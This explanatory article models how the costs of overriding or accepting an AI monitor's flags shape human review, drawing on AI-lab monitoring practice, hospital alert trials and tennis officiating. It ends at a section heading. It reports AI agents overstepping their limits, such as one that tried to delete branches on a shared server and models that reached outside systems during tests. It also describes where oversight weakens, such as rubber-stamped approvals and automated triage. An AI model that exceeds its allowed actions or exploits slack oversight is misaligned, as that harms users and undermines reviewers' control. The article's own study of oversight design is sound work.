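# How the cost of overriding an AI monitor's flag shapes human review

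## What happens after an AI monitor raises a flag, and what does each choice cost the reviewer?

An AI monitor automatically scores the actions of an AI system, or the messages of its users, and flags those that look harmful. In many organisations, a human reviewer decides what to do about each flag. The reviewer can accept the flag and block, escalate or report the item. The reviewer can also override the flag as mistaken or unimportant and let the item through.

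Accepting a flag and overriding it take different amounts of the reviewer's time and trouble, whether or not the item is harmful. This difference can affect the decision, which ideally would depend only on the evidence about the item. Override cost is the time and trouble that overriding takes the reviewer personally, and acceptance cost is the equivalent for accepting. A gap between them, in either direction, is an asymmetric override cost. Most of the evidence about how such gaps affect decisions comes from hospitals, courts and banks, where people were responding to automated warnings long before AI companies adopted the practice.

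### One flag from start to finish

Suppose an engineer asks a coding agent, an AI system that writes code and runs commands on a computer, to clear out old test data. The agent searches for folders with likely names, finds one on a drive that several teams share, and issues a command to delete it. This example is invented, but cases like it are ordinary. *How we built Claude Code auto mode*, Anthropic's account of its own coding agent, describes an incident in which a user asked the agent to clean up old branches (parallel copies of a codebase) and it tried to delete the ones on the shared server. The user may have meant only the copies on their own machine.

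The monitor compares the command with the request and flags the deletion. A reviewer opens the case and sees the command, the request, and perhaps a line about why the monitor flagged it. The case doesn't show who owns the folder, whether a backup exists, or whether the engineer had this folder in mind, so the reviewer has to ask somebody to find out. The reviewer can override the flag after a glance, and the folder is deleted. The reviewer can also block the command and ask the engineer to name the folder, or escalate to a senior colleague. Escalating counts as accepting the flag, because the reviewer is treating it as possibly real and somebody now has to spend time on it.

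The reviewer's work depends on whether the monitor holds an action until a decision is made or reads the record afterwards. OpenAI's *Misalignment monitoring*, a guide for developers using the company's models, warns that an action may already have finished by the time the monitor flags it, and that stopping the agent does not undo it. The reviewer of a late flag then has to compare what the agent did with what it was meant to do, and check every change already made. Jarmak (2026), in *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents*, distinguishes advisory review, where the action can still go ahead after a reviewer records a rejection, from a gate, which ties the decision to a mechanism that can enforce it. Reviewers have little reason to put effort into a rejection if they know it will not change anything.

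### Who reviews flags at AI companies

AI companies now run monitors on their own agents, which write most of the code at some of these companies. Anthropic's *Risk Report: February 2026* described the monitoring of its coding agent, Claude Code. For more than 90% of employees, an AI supervisor checked at least a tenth of the agent's code edits and commands, and it raised about 10,000 flags a week. A second model removed common kinds of false alarm, and another tool summarised what remained. A researcher then read the summaries, plus about 20 full transcripts a week. By August, there were roughly 100,000 flags a week and people read about 50 transcripts, or one for every 2,000 flags, according to figures that Pistillo, Mengesha and colleagues (2026), in *Handoff at Frontier AI Companies*, collected from Anthropic's later publications. Software sorts, summarises or discards the rest, so the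 reviewer sees a selection made by other models.

OpenAI relies more on urgent response. According to Help Net Security's *OpenAI puts major frontier AI training run on hold over cyber risks*, classifiers inspect the models' activity as it happens and pass concerns to automated investigators. The company aims to issue an alert within 30 minutes. Likely violations of critical security boundaries go to safety, security and research teams, which OpenAI expects to pause the activity. CyberScoop, a security news site, reported that the work will pause automatically if issues remain unresolved. This is an escalation default, meaning what happens to a flagged item until someone decides, or if no one does. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes an earlier case in which the company paused internal access to a model built for long tasks, after failures that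 its earlier tests had not captured. It then added monitoring of whole sequences of actions before restoring limited access.

In one incident, most of the delay came after a person had begun reviewing the flag. Pistillo and colleagues cite an OpenAI report in which the monitor flagged an agent's behaviour within 15 minutes and a person began reviewing it three minutes later. The run ended 2.5 hours after that. OpenAI's timings do not explain the delay, but stopping a run is the step where the reviewer has to interrupt other people's work.

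Many more people review AI agents' actions without having the job title of reviewer. By default, Claude Code needs its user's approval before it runs commands or changes files, so every user is also a reviewer. OpenAI's coding agent, Codex, has similar checkpoints. OpenAI's list of them includes requests for wider system permissions, blocked network connections, and edits outside the folders where the agent may write. Within OpenAI, Codex also needs approval before it contacts an unfamiliar internet domain. Fixed rules usually trigger these prompts, whereas a monitor flags actions that look suspicious, but the person faces the same choice. Clicking "approve" lets the action through, so it is an override in the terms used above.

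Anthropic reports that users approve 93% of such prompts. In its February risk report, the company judged users' caution to be low, probably because the overwhelming majority of reviews turn up nothing malicious. Most users had also set the agent to approve code changes and simple commands automatically. Gomes and McPeak of Cursor, another maker of coding tools, write in *Governing agent autonomy with Auto-review* that people stop reading carefully after enough prompts.

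All three companies have responded by handing most approvals to software. *Auto-review of agent actions without synchronous human oversight* (Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues, 2026) describes OpenAI's version, in which a separate agent approves or denies actions that cross a boundary. Anthropic's version tells a blocked agent to find a safer route and brings in the user only after three denials in a row or 20 in a session. A false alarm then usually makes the agent retry once and requires nothing from the user, who is spared most of the burden of accepting a flag.

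Monitors also look for misuse by people. Anthropic's risk report mentions automated systems that screen for particular dangers such as bioweapons development. These flags matter only if they reach a reviewer. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* reports that a software setting meant for internal use switched off blocking and logging on the platforms where contractors give feedback on the company's models. About 50,000 people had access under this setting. Until April 2026 no flagged exchange reached any review mechanism, so changing reviewers' incentives would not have helped.

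### Why most flags can be false alarms

A false alarm is a flag on a harmless item. A miss is a harmful item that gets through because the monitor never flagged it or a reviewer overrode the flag. Precision is the share of flags that point to real problems, and people easily confuse it with the monitor's accuracy.

Take a monitor that watches 100,000 actions by coding agents, of which 1 in 1,000 is harmful. It catches 90% of the harmful actions and flags 1% of the harmless ones. There are 100 harmful actions, so it flags 90 and misses 10. There are 99,900 harmless actions, and 1% of those is 999. The reviewer's queue holds 1,089 flags, and 90 of them are real:

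precision = 90 / (90 + 999) ≈ 8.3%

When 1 action in 1,000 is harmful, a monitor that wrongly flags only 1% of harmless actions raises about eleven false alarms for every real problem it catches, mostly because harm is so rare. If 1 action in 10,000 were harmful and the monitor stayed the same, only about 0.9% of its flags would be correct. If harm stayed at 1 in 1,000 and the monitor flagged only 0.1% of harmless actions, about 47% of its flags would be correct.

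The same arithmetic applies to real systems. Anthropic tested a two-stage replacement for user approvals. The fast first stage blocked 8.5% of harmless actions and let through 6.6% of dangerous ones. Adding a slower second stage cut the share of harmless actions blocked to 0.4% but raised the share of dangerous actions let through to 17%, measured on a small set of 52 real cases. If 1 in 1,000 actions were dangerous, precision would rise from about 1% after the first stage to about 17% after both. The designers of any such system have to choose how many more missed dangerous actions to accept for higher precision.

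Anthropic faced a more extreme case when it searched its own records after finding that its models had reached outside systems during tests. A first scan of roughly 481 million transcripts picked out 9.2 million, just under 2%. A Claude model reviewed those, and the search re-identified the four incidents the company already knew about. The first scan looked for signs of internet access, a much broader category than harm, so four in 9.2 million is not a fair measure of a monitor's precision. But the volume does show why no company could have people review everything such a scan picks out.

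The reviewer in the worked example is therefore right to expect a false alarm at the start of each case, and doing so isn't lazy. Problems arise when personal costs also push the reviewer to dismiss the flag, or push strongly toward upholding it.

### What each choice costs the reviewer

In the example of the folder on the shared drive, the most obvious burden on the reviewer is time. Overriding the flag takes a few seconds, while accepting it means finding the owner, waiting for a reply and explaining the delay to the engineer. Even the few seconds add up across a full queue. *Oversight Has a Capacity* (2026) treats the reviewer's attention as a budget, and each escalation uses some of it and makes rubber-stamping more likely.

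Whoever designs the review process decides whether blocking an agent or dismissing a flag requires paperwork. One company may ask for an incident report whenever a reviewer blocks an agent, while another may ask for a written reason whenever a reviewer dismisses a flag. Even if the forms were equally long, the first would discourage blocking and the second would discourage dismissing flags.

Any blame comes later and depends on the outcome. If the reviewer allowed the deletion and the folder held another team's only copy of its results, people can see in the log who allowed it. If the reviewer blocked a harmless deletion, the engineer lost an hour and probably nobody will ask why. Reviewers are therefore usually blamed for overriding flags, though one who halted an expensive training run over a false alarm might be blamed too.

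A reviewer's reputation with colleagues can also suffer, even without a bad outcome or an inquiry. A reviewer who wakes a senior engineer at three in the morning for a false alarm loses some standing, and loses more the second time. In a workplace that values caution, reviewers instead lose standing by dismissing flags too readily.

These burdens on the reviewer are separate from the harm a wrong decision causes. The organisation bears the lost data and delayed projects, and a customer whom the monitor flagged bears a wrongful account suspension. A sensible reviewer will consider that harm and block on thinner evidence when a miss would do more damage. The harm would be the same whoever reviewed the flag, whereas the phone call and the awkward conversation fall on the particular reviewer. The distinction is less clear when someone approves their own agent's actions, because a delay to the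 task also delays them. Even then, a mistaken approval harms the other teams on the shared drive.

If overriding is the easier choice, a reviewer might override nine in ten of the 1,089 flags without checking them. On average, 81 of the 90 harmful actions that the monitor flagged would then go through. Including the 10 that the monitor missed, 91 of the 100 harmful actions would succeed. If overriding is the harder choice, the same reviewer might instead accept nine in ten flags without checking them. An average of 19 harmful actions would then succeed, but about 899 harmless actions would be blocked or investigated, with most of the burden falling on people other than the reviewer.

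The override rate, the share of flags that reviewers override, is not enough to tell good reviewing from bad. A reviewer who judged all 1,089 flags correctly would override 999 of them, or 92%, slightly more than the careless reviewer did. Anthropic's 93% is not enough to show inattention either, because if dangerous commands are as rare as in the example, users with perfect judgement would approve an even larger share. The company's own assessment of how its employees review commands is better evidence of inattention.

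Other workplaces divide these costs differently. The table shows how the work is typically organised, but not whether the costs affect people's decisions.

| Setting and typical flag | Accepting the flag | Overriding the flag | Cheaper for the reviewer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hospitals: a drug-safety warning on a prescription | Change the order | Click past, type a reason, or phone someone | Depends on the design of the warning |
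| Courts: a high risk score for a defendant | Detain, or set stricter terms | Release, sometimes with written reasons | Usually accepting, because a released defendant may offend again |
| Banks: a suspicious payment | Investigate and report to the authorities | Close the alert with a note that an examiner may read | Overriding in time, accepting in blame |
| Content moderation: a post that may break the rules | Remove it | Leave it up | Depends on which error the platform or the law punishes |
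| Security operations centres: unusual activity on a network | Open an incident, perhaps wake a colleague | Close the alert | Overriding, unless a breach follows |
| Approval of AI agents' actions: a command that needs permission | Refuse and redirect the agent | Click "approve" | Overriding |

A hospital's place on this scale depends on how its software is set up. Some warnings close with one click, while a hard stop, which the user cannot dismiss alone, can require a phone call to a pharmacist. An AI company can make the same kind of change to an approval prompt in an afternoon. OpenAI's guide for outside developers already describes a stricter arrangement, in which a conversation generally cannot be resumed once the monitor has stopped it. A developer who is sure that the flag was a false alarm still has to start the work again.

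## How do unequal costs change what a sensible reviewer decides?

Personal costs can change a reviewer's decisions even if the reviewer is careful, unbiased and concerned about the harm from either kind of mistake. Economists have modelled a similar problem, in which a person is penalised for going against a machine's advice and being wrong. Their model covers blame and, in a variant, paperwork. A small extension adds the cost of accepting a flag and the choice of whether to look into the case at all.

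### A price for being wrong against the machine

*Algorithmic Assistance with Recommendation-Dependent Preferences* (McLaughlin and Spiess, 2022) describes a person who gets a recommendation from an algorithm and then chooses between a safe action and a risky one. Its running example is a judge who can jail a defendant, which is the safe choice, or release them. With a monitor, a flag is a recommendation to play safe, so accepting it is the safe action and overriding it is the risky one.

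The organisation that designs the algorithm loses something from either kind of error. Call the loss from accepting a false alarm F and the loss from a miss M. Correct decisions cost nothing. If p is the chance that the flag is real, overriding has an expected loss of pM and accepting has an expected loss of (1 − p)F. Overriding is at least as good as accepting whenever

p ≤ F / (F + M)

If a miss is nine times as bad as a false alarm, a reviewer should override flags that have at most a 10% chance of being real and uphold the rest.

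The person who decides cares about the same two losses but also suffers an extra loss, B, after overriding a flag that turns out to be real. A judge who releases a defendant who then reoffends is in more trouble if the algorithm had advised jail. The person's threshold is therefore lower than the organisation's:

p ≤ F / (F + M + B)

McLaughlin and Spiess also allow for an extra loss when someone is recommended the risky option but wrongly chooses the safe one. This loss matters less here because items without a flag rarely reach a reviewer.

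B matters most when the evidence is poor, and has no effect on a reviewer who is certain of the answer, since that reviewer expects to make no error. McLaughlin and Spiess prove that as B grows, the person follows the recommendation at least as often, and the organisation's own expected loss rises or stays the same. The loss can rise because the person often knows something the algorithm doesn't, and stops acting on it.

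In one of their examples, with numbers added, the monitor and the reviewer each have a score between 0 and 1 for an item, with every value equally likely. The item is harmful if the two scores add up to at least 1. The monitor flags the item if its own score is above 0.5, and the reviewer sees the flag but not the monitor's score. If each type of error carries a loss of 1, the reviewer should override when their own score is 0.25 or less. They will then be wrong about 12.5% of flags, and half of these errors are wrong overrides. With an extra loss of 2 for a wrong override, the reviewer overrides only at 0.125 or less. Wrong overrides fall from about 6% of flags to under 2%, but wrong acceptances rise from about 6% to 14%, so the reviewer makes more mistakes overall. In extreme cases the organisation would do better to give no recommendation, and McLaughlin and Spiess propose withholding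 some recommendations.

B can come from institutions. A doctor who departs from accepted practice is more exposed to a malpractice suit if the patient is harmed. A hiring manager finds it harder to explain a poor employee if that person had done badly on a pre-employment test. These penalties are usually lopsided because the harm from being too cautious tends to stay hidden. Nobody can observe what a jailed defendant would have done if released, and often nobody learns what a blocked command would have done.

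B can also come from the reviewer's own psychology. In prospect theory, a standard account of risky choice, people compare outcomes with a reference point and give losses more weight than gains of the same size. McLaughlin and Spiess take the recommended action as the reference point. If losses count λ times as much as gains, B equals (λ − 1)M. When M is nine times F and losses count double, the threshold falls from 0.10 to about 0.05. An organisation that promised never to punish an honest override would remove the institutional penalty but not its reviewers' loss aversion.

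A compulsory override form takes the same time whether the override was right or wrong, so it acts as a flat cost on every override. McLaughlin and Spiess consider a variant in which any departure from the recommendation has such a cost, d. The threshold after a flag becomes (F − d) / (F + M), or zero if d exceeds F. A large enough flat cost makes people follow a recommendation that they know to be wrong, which blame for errors never does. McLaughlin and Spiess suspect that this variant is less realistic for the doctors and judges they have in mind, but think it fits a designer who imposes this cost on every deviation regardless of the outcome.

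### One rule for blame, paperwork and acceptance costs

McLaughlin and Spiess treat blame and flat costs separately, and they attach no separate cost to following the recommendation. Their reasoning extends easily to a rule that combines all three, but that rule and the calculations below are not in their paper.

Let a be the acceptance cost, which the reviewer pays for every accepted flag, real or not. Let d be the paperwork for every override. F, M and B keep their meanings. The expected costs are

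accepting: a + (1 − p)F

overriding: d + p(M + B)

The reviewer overrides when overriding costs no more than accepting, which gives

p ≤ (F + a − d) / (F + M + B)

We can measure costs in hours of work. Accepting a false alarm takes an engineer one hour, so F = 1. A miss takes nine hours to repair, so M = 9. The table starts from these values and changes one personal cost at a time. The last column uses the flag from the earlier worked example, which had an 8.3% chance of being real.

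| Personal cost | Calculation | Threshold | Decision on the 8.3% flag |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1 / 10 | 0.10 | Override |
| Blame the reviewer would give up 10 hours to avoid (B = 10) | 1 / 20 | 0.05 | Accept |
| An override form that takes 48 minutes (d = 0.8) | 0.2 / 10 | 0.02 | Accept |
| An incident report that takes 4 hours (a = 4) | 5 / 10 | 0.50 | Override |

The evidence about the flag is the same in every row. The override form moves the threshold further than the blame does, even though the blame is more than twelve times as large. This is because the reviewer has to fill in the form on every override but is blamed only if the flag was real, which is unlikely. A company that wants to encourage caution could easily underestimate how much a form affects reviewers' decisions.

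The incident report doesn't change the decision on this flag, because the reviewer would have overridden it anyway. But it would lead the reviewer to override a flag with a 40% chance of being real, even though the expected harm is 3.6 hours for overriding and 0.6 hours for accepting.

If the form takes as long as the delay it would prevent (d = F), the threshold is zero. The reviewer then accepts every flag that has any chance of being real and is indifferent about flags that are certainly false. If the form takes slightly longer, the reviewer accepts those too. The engineer then loses an hour on a command the reviewer knows is harmless, because clearing it would have taken the reviewer more than an hour. Better training in spotting false alarms would not help, because the reviewer has not misjudged the evidence.

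So far the reviewer has counted the engineer's lost hour as if it were their own. Many reviewers won't, especially if they never meet the engineer. If the reviewer ignores F, the threshold becomes (a − d) / (M + B). If neither decision requires paperwork, the threshold is zero, and the reviewer accepts any flag that might be real. If only overriding requires a form, however short, the reviewer accepts even flags known to be false. Adding paperwork for accepting flags would partly correct this by standing in for the harm that the reviewer ignores.

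Blame can likewise correct a reviewer who undervalues misses. Suppose a miss takes 9 hours of other people's time, but the reviewer counts only 3 of them. Without blame, the reviewer's threshold is 0.25, much too high from the organisation's point of view. Adding blame equivalent to 6 hours (B = 6) returns it to 0.10. McLaughlin and Spiess initially assume that the organisation and the person agree about how harmful errors are. When they relax that assumption, they find that a penalty for deviating can improve decisions if the two disagree from the start. Whether an asymmetric override cost is harmful therefore depends on what the reviewer would do without it. Equal paperwork on both sides cancels out of the rule, so it doesn't ensure good decisions when the reviewer undervalues one of the harms.

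### When it pays to look

In McLaughlin and Spiess's model, the person can't gather more information. A reviewer of flags usually can, by finding the folder's owner or reading the rest of the agent's transcript, but has to decide whether doing so is worth the time.

Suppose a check costs k and always reveals the truth. The reviewer then accepts the flag if it is real and overrides it if it is false, for a total expected cost of

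checking: k + pa + (1 − p)d

Checking is worthwhile if this is less than both the cost of accepting unseen and the cost of overriding unseen. A reviewer who would otherwise override gains by checking when k is below p(M + B + d − a). A reviewer who would otherwise accept gains when k is below (1 − p)(F + a − d). The lower limit applies. The results for the 8.3% flag are as follows.

| Personal cost | Choice without a check | Most that a check is worth | Choice if a check takes half an hour |
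|---|---|---|---|
| None | Override | 0.74 | Check |
| Blame (B = 10) | Accept | 0.92 | Check |
| Override form (d = 0.8) | Accept | 0.18 | Accept unseen |
| Incident report (a = 4) | Override | 0.41 | Override unseen |

If overriding a flag requires a form, a reviewer has little reason to find out that the flag is false, because they would then have to fill in the form. Having to write an incident report similarly discourages reviewers from finding real problems. The risk of blame makes checking more attractive, because a reviewer who checks first can override a false flag without that risk.

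Personal costs can add hundreds of hours to the total for the whole queue. If all 1,089 flags in the earlier example are equally likely to be real and each check takes half an hour, a reviewer with no personal costs checks them all, which takes about 545 hours. With the override form, the reviewer accepts them all unseen, and the false alarms take up 999 hours of engineers' time. With the incident report, the reviewer overrides them all unseen, and the misses lead to a loss of 810 hours. With blame, the reviewer still checks everything, so the total stays at 545 hours. The forms may produce records that the organisation values, but those records would have to be worth several hundred hours here to justify the forms.

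Both effects have limits. In this example, override paperwork discourages checking only once it takes longer than about 11 minutes. The first few minutes make checking slightly more attractive, because they make overriding without checking less appealing. Blame stops adding to the value of a check once B exceeds about 2. Beyond that point, a reviewer who doesn't check will accept the flag, and a heavier penalty for misses doesn't make accepting any worse.

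Checking a flag is worthwhile only when the reviewer is uncertain enough about whether it is real. If a check takes half an hour and there is no personal burden on the reviewer, checking is worthwhile when the flag has between about a 6% and a 50% chance of being real. With the incident report, that range becomes 10% to 90%. With the override form, checking is never worthwhile.

Huang, Xiao and Vishnoi (2026), in *Delegation and Verification under AI*, reach a similar result for workers who can delegate a task to an AI system and choose how hard to check its output. In their model, a worker who finds an error has to redo the task, and the expected cost of doing so discourages checking, much as the incident report does here. They also show that a tiny difference in checking skill can determine whether a worker who delegates verifies the output or doesn't check it at all. Either choice can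 be sensible given the costs the worker faces. A company might therefore lengthen a form several times without visible effect, and then find that checking stops. With many reviewers, who differ in skill and patience, the change would probably be more gradual.

AI reviewers can show the same sharp switch. In *Counting the Bandages* (2026), one Claude model checked drafts written by another. The test set the error rate, and the reviewer was told what it was. Nine lookups were enough to cover every line. In 96% of 120 reviews, the reviewer made either no lookups or all nine, and it switched between the two at a stated error rate somewhere between 2% and 5%. This isn't evidence about people, but AI companies already use models to sort flags before a person sees them, so the sorting may stop quite suddenly when real problems become rare.

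Rare harm makes the human reviewer's job harder too. If the flag had only a 0.9% chance of being real, as in the earlier example with rarer harm, a perfect check would be worth about 0.08, or five minutes. The company would need to raise B to about 47 to make a half-hour check worthwhile. Wharton AI & Analytics Initiative's *When Better AI Makes Oversight Harder* describes research by Hamsa Bastani and Gérard Cachon that reaches the same conclusion about AI tools in general: the less often a tool fails, the more it costs to motivate people to check it. Making the check quicker is usually better than imposing a penalty that large. Jarmak discusses studies of overreliance on AI in which people engaged more with the task when checking took less effort and when the cost of an error was more salient.

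When checking is costly, a flag could make decisions worse even if nobody punished overrides. *Does AI Help or Harm?* (2026) shows that AI advice can have this effect when people bear a cost to get their own information. However, its literature review cites an earlier finding by Boyacı, Canyakmaz and de Véricourt that machine predictions never reduce decision quality in a simple setting with two possible states, two actions and a standard measure of information costs. Accepting or overriding a flag is close to that setting, so the personal cost of overriding is probably the bigger worry.

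### Checks that miss things

Whether blame encourages checking depends heavily on how reliable the check is. Suppose instead that a check finds 70% of real problems and never mistakes a harmless item for a harmful one. With no personal costs, the check's maximum value falls from 0.74 to 0.52. With B = 10, it falls from 0.92 to 0.45, so the penalty now makes the reviewer less willing to check. A reviewer who checks, finds nothing and overrides the flag could still be blamed for a problem the check missed, but accepting the flag avoids that risk.

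In this example, the penalty discourages checking whenever a check finds fewer than about 79% of real problems. If it finds fewer than about 42%, the reviewer accepts the flag without checking, even when checking takes no effort. Reviewers of AI agents may well be in this position, since the case file often lacks the one fact needed to decide the case. Punishing them for misses would then lead them to accept more flags and investigate less. Huang and colleagues likewise find that changing workers' incentives can help the institution up to a point and then hurt it, or the reverse.

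Professional tennis provides some evidence from outside the laboratory. From 2006, players at many tournaments could challenge an official's call, and a camera system called Hawk-Eye then showed the whole stadium where the ball had landed. A mistaken "out" call was more awkward to reverse than a mistaken "in" call because it had already stopped play. The umpire had to decide whether to award the point or replay it, and players could dispute that decision too.

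*Human Responses to Algorithmic Correction* (Almog, Gauriot and colleagues, 2024) compares officials' initial calls in 109 matches without these challenges and 589 matches with them. Officials were more reluctant to call "out" when challenges were available. Mistaken "in" calls rose by 8.6 percentage points for balls that landed up to 20 mm outside the line, and mistaken "out" calls fell by 4.1 points for balls that landed up to 20 mm inside it. The threshold rule predicts this shift when one kind of error becomes more unpleasant to make.

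Accuracy improved mainly on non-serve shots, which are much slower than serves. Mistakes on these shots fell by about 17% when the ball landed within 100 mm of the line. On serves within 20 mm of the line, the hardest calls, the mistake rate rose by 7.3 percentage points from about 32%. Almog and colleagues suggest that attention helps more on slower balls, though they could not observe effort directly. Tournaments did not adopt the system at random, and when the comparison is limited to events observed both with and without it, the shift in calls keeps its direction but is no longer statistically significant. Officials also have to call each ball immediately and can't look for more evidence. The study is therefore better evidence that people change their thresholds than that blame makes them investigate.

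### Reviewers who do not calculate

Reviewers don't calculate (F + a − d) / (F + M + B) before deciding, so the rule is useful only if they behave roughly as though they did. It belongs to a family of results in signal detection theory, which studies how people tell a signal from noise. *Affective Bias Through the Lens of Signal Detection Theory* gives the standard version, in which the best cut-off depends on how common each possibility is and on the gains and losses from each answer.

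Experiments suggest that people move their cut-offs in the right direction but not far enough. *Type-1 and type-2 decisions feature computational noise of similar magnitude* reports on about 200 people per condition, who shifted their judgements when rewards or expectations favoured one answer. In every condition, they shifted less than they needed to in order to earn the most.

People underreact even when it is clear which error to avoid. In the memory experiments reported in *Dubious decision evidence and criterion flexibility in recognition memory*, participants had little or nothing useful to remember and could have avoided the more serious error by following a simple rule. On average, they still made that error at least a quarter of the time, even though they were reprimanded after each one. This changed little when the error cost them their own money. Most participants preferred to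 use whatever weak evidence they had.

Real thresholds would therefore probably be less extreme than 0.02 or 0.50, and the direction of each effect is more trustworthy than its size. The experiments involved quick, artificial judgements, and none required anyone to fill in a form. Reviewers may respond more fully to paperwork than to blame, because paperwork is immediate and certain while blame is delayed and usually never comes. That would widen the gap the formula already predicts between the two.

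### Costs that tell the reviewer something

The calculations also assume that paperwork and blame don't change the reviewer's beliefs, but they might. If a company requires a phone call before anyone can override a certain kind of flag, a new reviewer could reasonably conclude that misses of that kind are serious. Suppose the reviewer decides that a miss would take 19 hours to repair, rather than the 9 they had assumed. The threshold then falls from 0.10 to 0.05, the same drop as with B = 10.

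An observer who saw only the reviewer's decisions could not tell these cases apart. If the miss really would lose the company 19 hours, the reviewer has learned something true and the company should welcome the change. But if the company attaches the same phone call to every flag, the reviewer has been misled and will be too cautious about minor flags, even on days when the call is quick. Telling reviewers how serious each kind of miss is would make the two cases much easier to distinguish. If overrides still fell when the paperwork grew, the paperwork itself would be the likely cause. Research on bail decisions in Kentucky comes close to such a test, because it separates the effect of a recommendation from the effect of the risk information behind it.

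## What happened in hospitals when warnings were made easy or hard to override?

Doctors have worked with automated warnings for decades, and in a few randomised trials researchers made those warnings harder to override. When a doctor orders a drug on a computer, software checks the order against the patient's record and shows an alert (a flag, in the terms used above) if it finds a problem such as a recorded allergy, an unusually high dose or another drug that interacts badly with the new one. The doctor accepts the alert by cancelling or changing the order, and overrides it by keeping the order unchanged.

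### Warnings that close with a click

Doctors override most drug alerts. O'Sullivan, Starkey and Pirmohamed (2025), in *Exploring Alert Fatigue, Mitigation Strategies, and Enhancing Drug-Drug Interaction Alert Acceptance*, pooled studies of drug interaction alerts and found an override rate of 79.8%, with individual studies ranging from 55.4% to 95.7%. *Appropriateness of Overridden Alerts in Computerized Physician Order Entry* (2020) reviews 23 studies, covers many other kinds of alert, and reports average override rates between 46.2% and 96.2%.

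Overriding an alert usually takes a click or two. In one set of measurements, providers closed most alerts in under three seconds and spent less than a minute a month on them. Accepting an alert can take much longer, because the doctor may have to choose another drug and explain the change to the patient.

Many alerts are wrong, so these override rates are not necessarily alarming. In 15 of the 23 studies, researchers also reported what share of overrides were appropriate, usually after pharmacists or doctors compared them with guidelines and the patient's chart. The share ranged from 29.4% to 100%. The table gives some of the figures. Its last column multiplies the override rate by the share of overrides judged inappropriate, which assumes that the overrides the experts judged were typical.

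| Alerts and setting | Overridden | Overrides judged appropriate | Inappropriate overrides per 100 alerts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Several kinds, academic medical centre | 96.2% | 84.5% | 15 |
| Dose, intensive care | 93.0% | 88.8% | 10 |
| Dose for patients with poor kidney function, outpatients | 78.2% | 29.4% | 55 |
| Drug allergy, outpatients | 77.4% | 92.0% | 6 |
| Drug interaction, outpatients | 60.2% | 12.0% | 53 |
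| Duplicate drug, outpatients | 28.6% | 82.0% | 5 |

Doctors overrode the kidney alerts and the allergy alerts at almost the same rate, yet the kidney alerts led to about nine times as many inappropriate overrides. The medical centre where doctors overrode 96% of alerts did much better on inappropriate overrides than the clinics where doctors overrode 60% of drug-interaction alerts. At least 81 of every 100 alerts at the medical centre deserved an override, so doctors there who accepted more alerts without looking harder at them would mostly have made new mistakes.

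The override rate also depends on what researchers count. Hussain, Reynolds and Zheng (2019), in *Medication safety alert fatigue may be reduced via interaction design*, reviewed 39 articles and found that some researchers count clicks inside the alert window. Others search the patient's chart for a later change, since a doctor may dismiss the alert and then lower the dose anyway. Three articles used both methods, and the chart search gave acceptance rates about twice as high. In one, doctors accepted 18% of alerts according to the click count and 47% according to the chart search. Neither figure is quite right, because counting clicks misses later corrections, while searching the chart includes changes the doctor would have made without any alert.

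### Alert fatigue

The usual explanation for high override rates is alert fatigue. People see so many irrelevant alerts that they start to dismiss alerts by habit, including the few that matter. The idea comes from fields such as aviation and nuclear power. Hussain and colleagues mention a 1997 plane crash. Before it happened, the control tower's operators had disabled a low-altitude alarm because it was so often false.

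*Understanding "Alert Fatigue" in Primary Care* (2025) brings together nine studies of general practitioners, who complained of too many reminders and said that responding to them disrupted their work. But some doubted themselves after ignoring a reminder, so an override can be uncomfortable even when it takes one click and nobody will ask about it.

Researchers rarely specify how to tell whether alert fatigue is present. Ray, Wilson and colleagues (2026), in *Alert fatigue measurement in clinical decision support*, examined 22 systematic reviews and found a working definition in only one, which measured fatigue by the number of alerts. They had expected to find standard definitions and had to widen their search to any statistic about alerts. Most reviews reported how many alerts appeared or how many of them doctors overrode, but only three reported how many overrides were inappropriate.

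The gap probably exists because a hospital can count alerts and overrides from its computer logs, but somebody has to read charts to judge whether an override was reasonable. Hussain and colleagues suspect that such reviews are particularly expensive, and half of the articles they found that included one came from well-resourced academic institutions. A single average rate also doesn't show fatigue, which is a change over time.

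Without a definition, hospitals can end up treating the wrong problem. Ray and colleagues discuss the outpatient study that supplied the table's drug-interaction figures, in which override rates ranged from 24% for one kind of alert to 85% for another. Doctors who dismissed everything out of fatigue would have overridden every kind at a similar rate. These doctors were telling alerts apart, but they seem to have underestimated the drug-interaction alerts. Showing fewer of those alerts might therefore do less good than explaining more clearly how serious the interactions are, and it could let dangerous prescriptions through.

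A doctor may also override an alert after reading it carefully, because alerts of that kind are nearly always wrong. To distinguish this from fatigue, Ray and colleagues propose looking for a lasting fall in the share of alerts that people handle appropriately, compared with an earlier period and after allowing for other causes. Nobody has yet validated this measure, but it would not count a doctor who consistently and correctly overrides 95% of alerts as fatigued.

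### A warning that was almost impossible to dismiss

Warfarin prevents blood clots but causes bleeding if its effect is too strong. The antibiotic trimethoprim-sulfamethoxazole strengthens that effect, so doctors try to avoid giving the two together. In *Unintended effects of a computerized physician order entry nearly hard-stop alert*, Strom, Schinnar and Aberra (2010) tested an alert that all but prevented the combination. They randomly assigned 1,981 clinicians at two academic medical centres in Philadelphia to this near hard stop or to standard practice. Strom told HealthExec's *AIM Feature* that the team wanted to test a commercial product, and both hospitals used the same one for all inpatient orders.

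The desired response was to give up the order that had triggered the alert, which the researchers measured as not reordering the drug within ten minutes. Clinicians who faced the near hard stop gave the desired response to 111 of 194 alerts (57.2%), compared with 20 of 148 (13.5%) in the control group. Making the alert harder to override clearly changed what clinicians prescribed, although those who faced the near hard stop still reordered the drug 83 times.

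The researchers ended the trial early, after about six months, because the alert had delayed treatment for four patients who needed it immediately. Two were waiting for the antibiotic and two for warfarin. At the control group's rate, clinicians would have dropped about 26 of the 194 orders, so the near hard stop led them to drop about 85 more, or about 21 for each known delay. Whether the alert did more good than harm depends on how much bleeding it prevented, but the trial's main measure was what clinicians ordered.

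The delays occurred because a hard stop makes every override harder by the same amount, whether the doctor has overlooked the warfarin or has weighed the risk and has a patient with a dangerous infection. In terms of the threshold rule, the harm from accepting a false alarm was far greater for these four patients than for most, but the hard stop was just as difficult to override.

Researchers found the harm from too much caution, which usually goes unnoticed, because they were tracking what happened to patients. If the hospitals had tracked only how often clinicians overrode the alert, they would have recorded a success.

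### Asking for a reason

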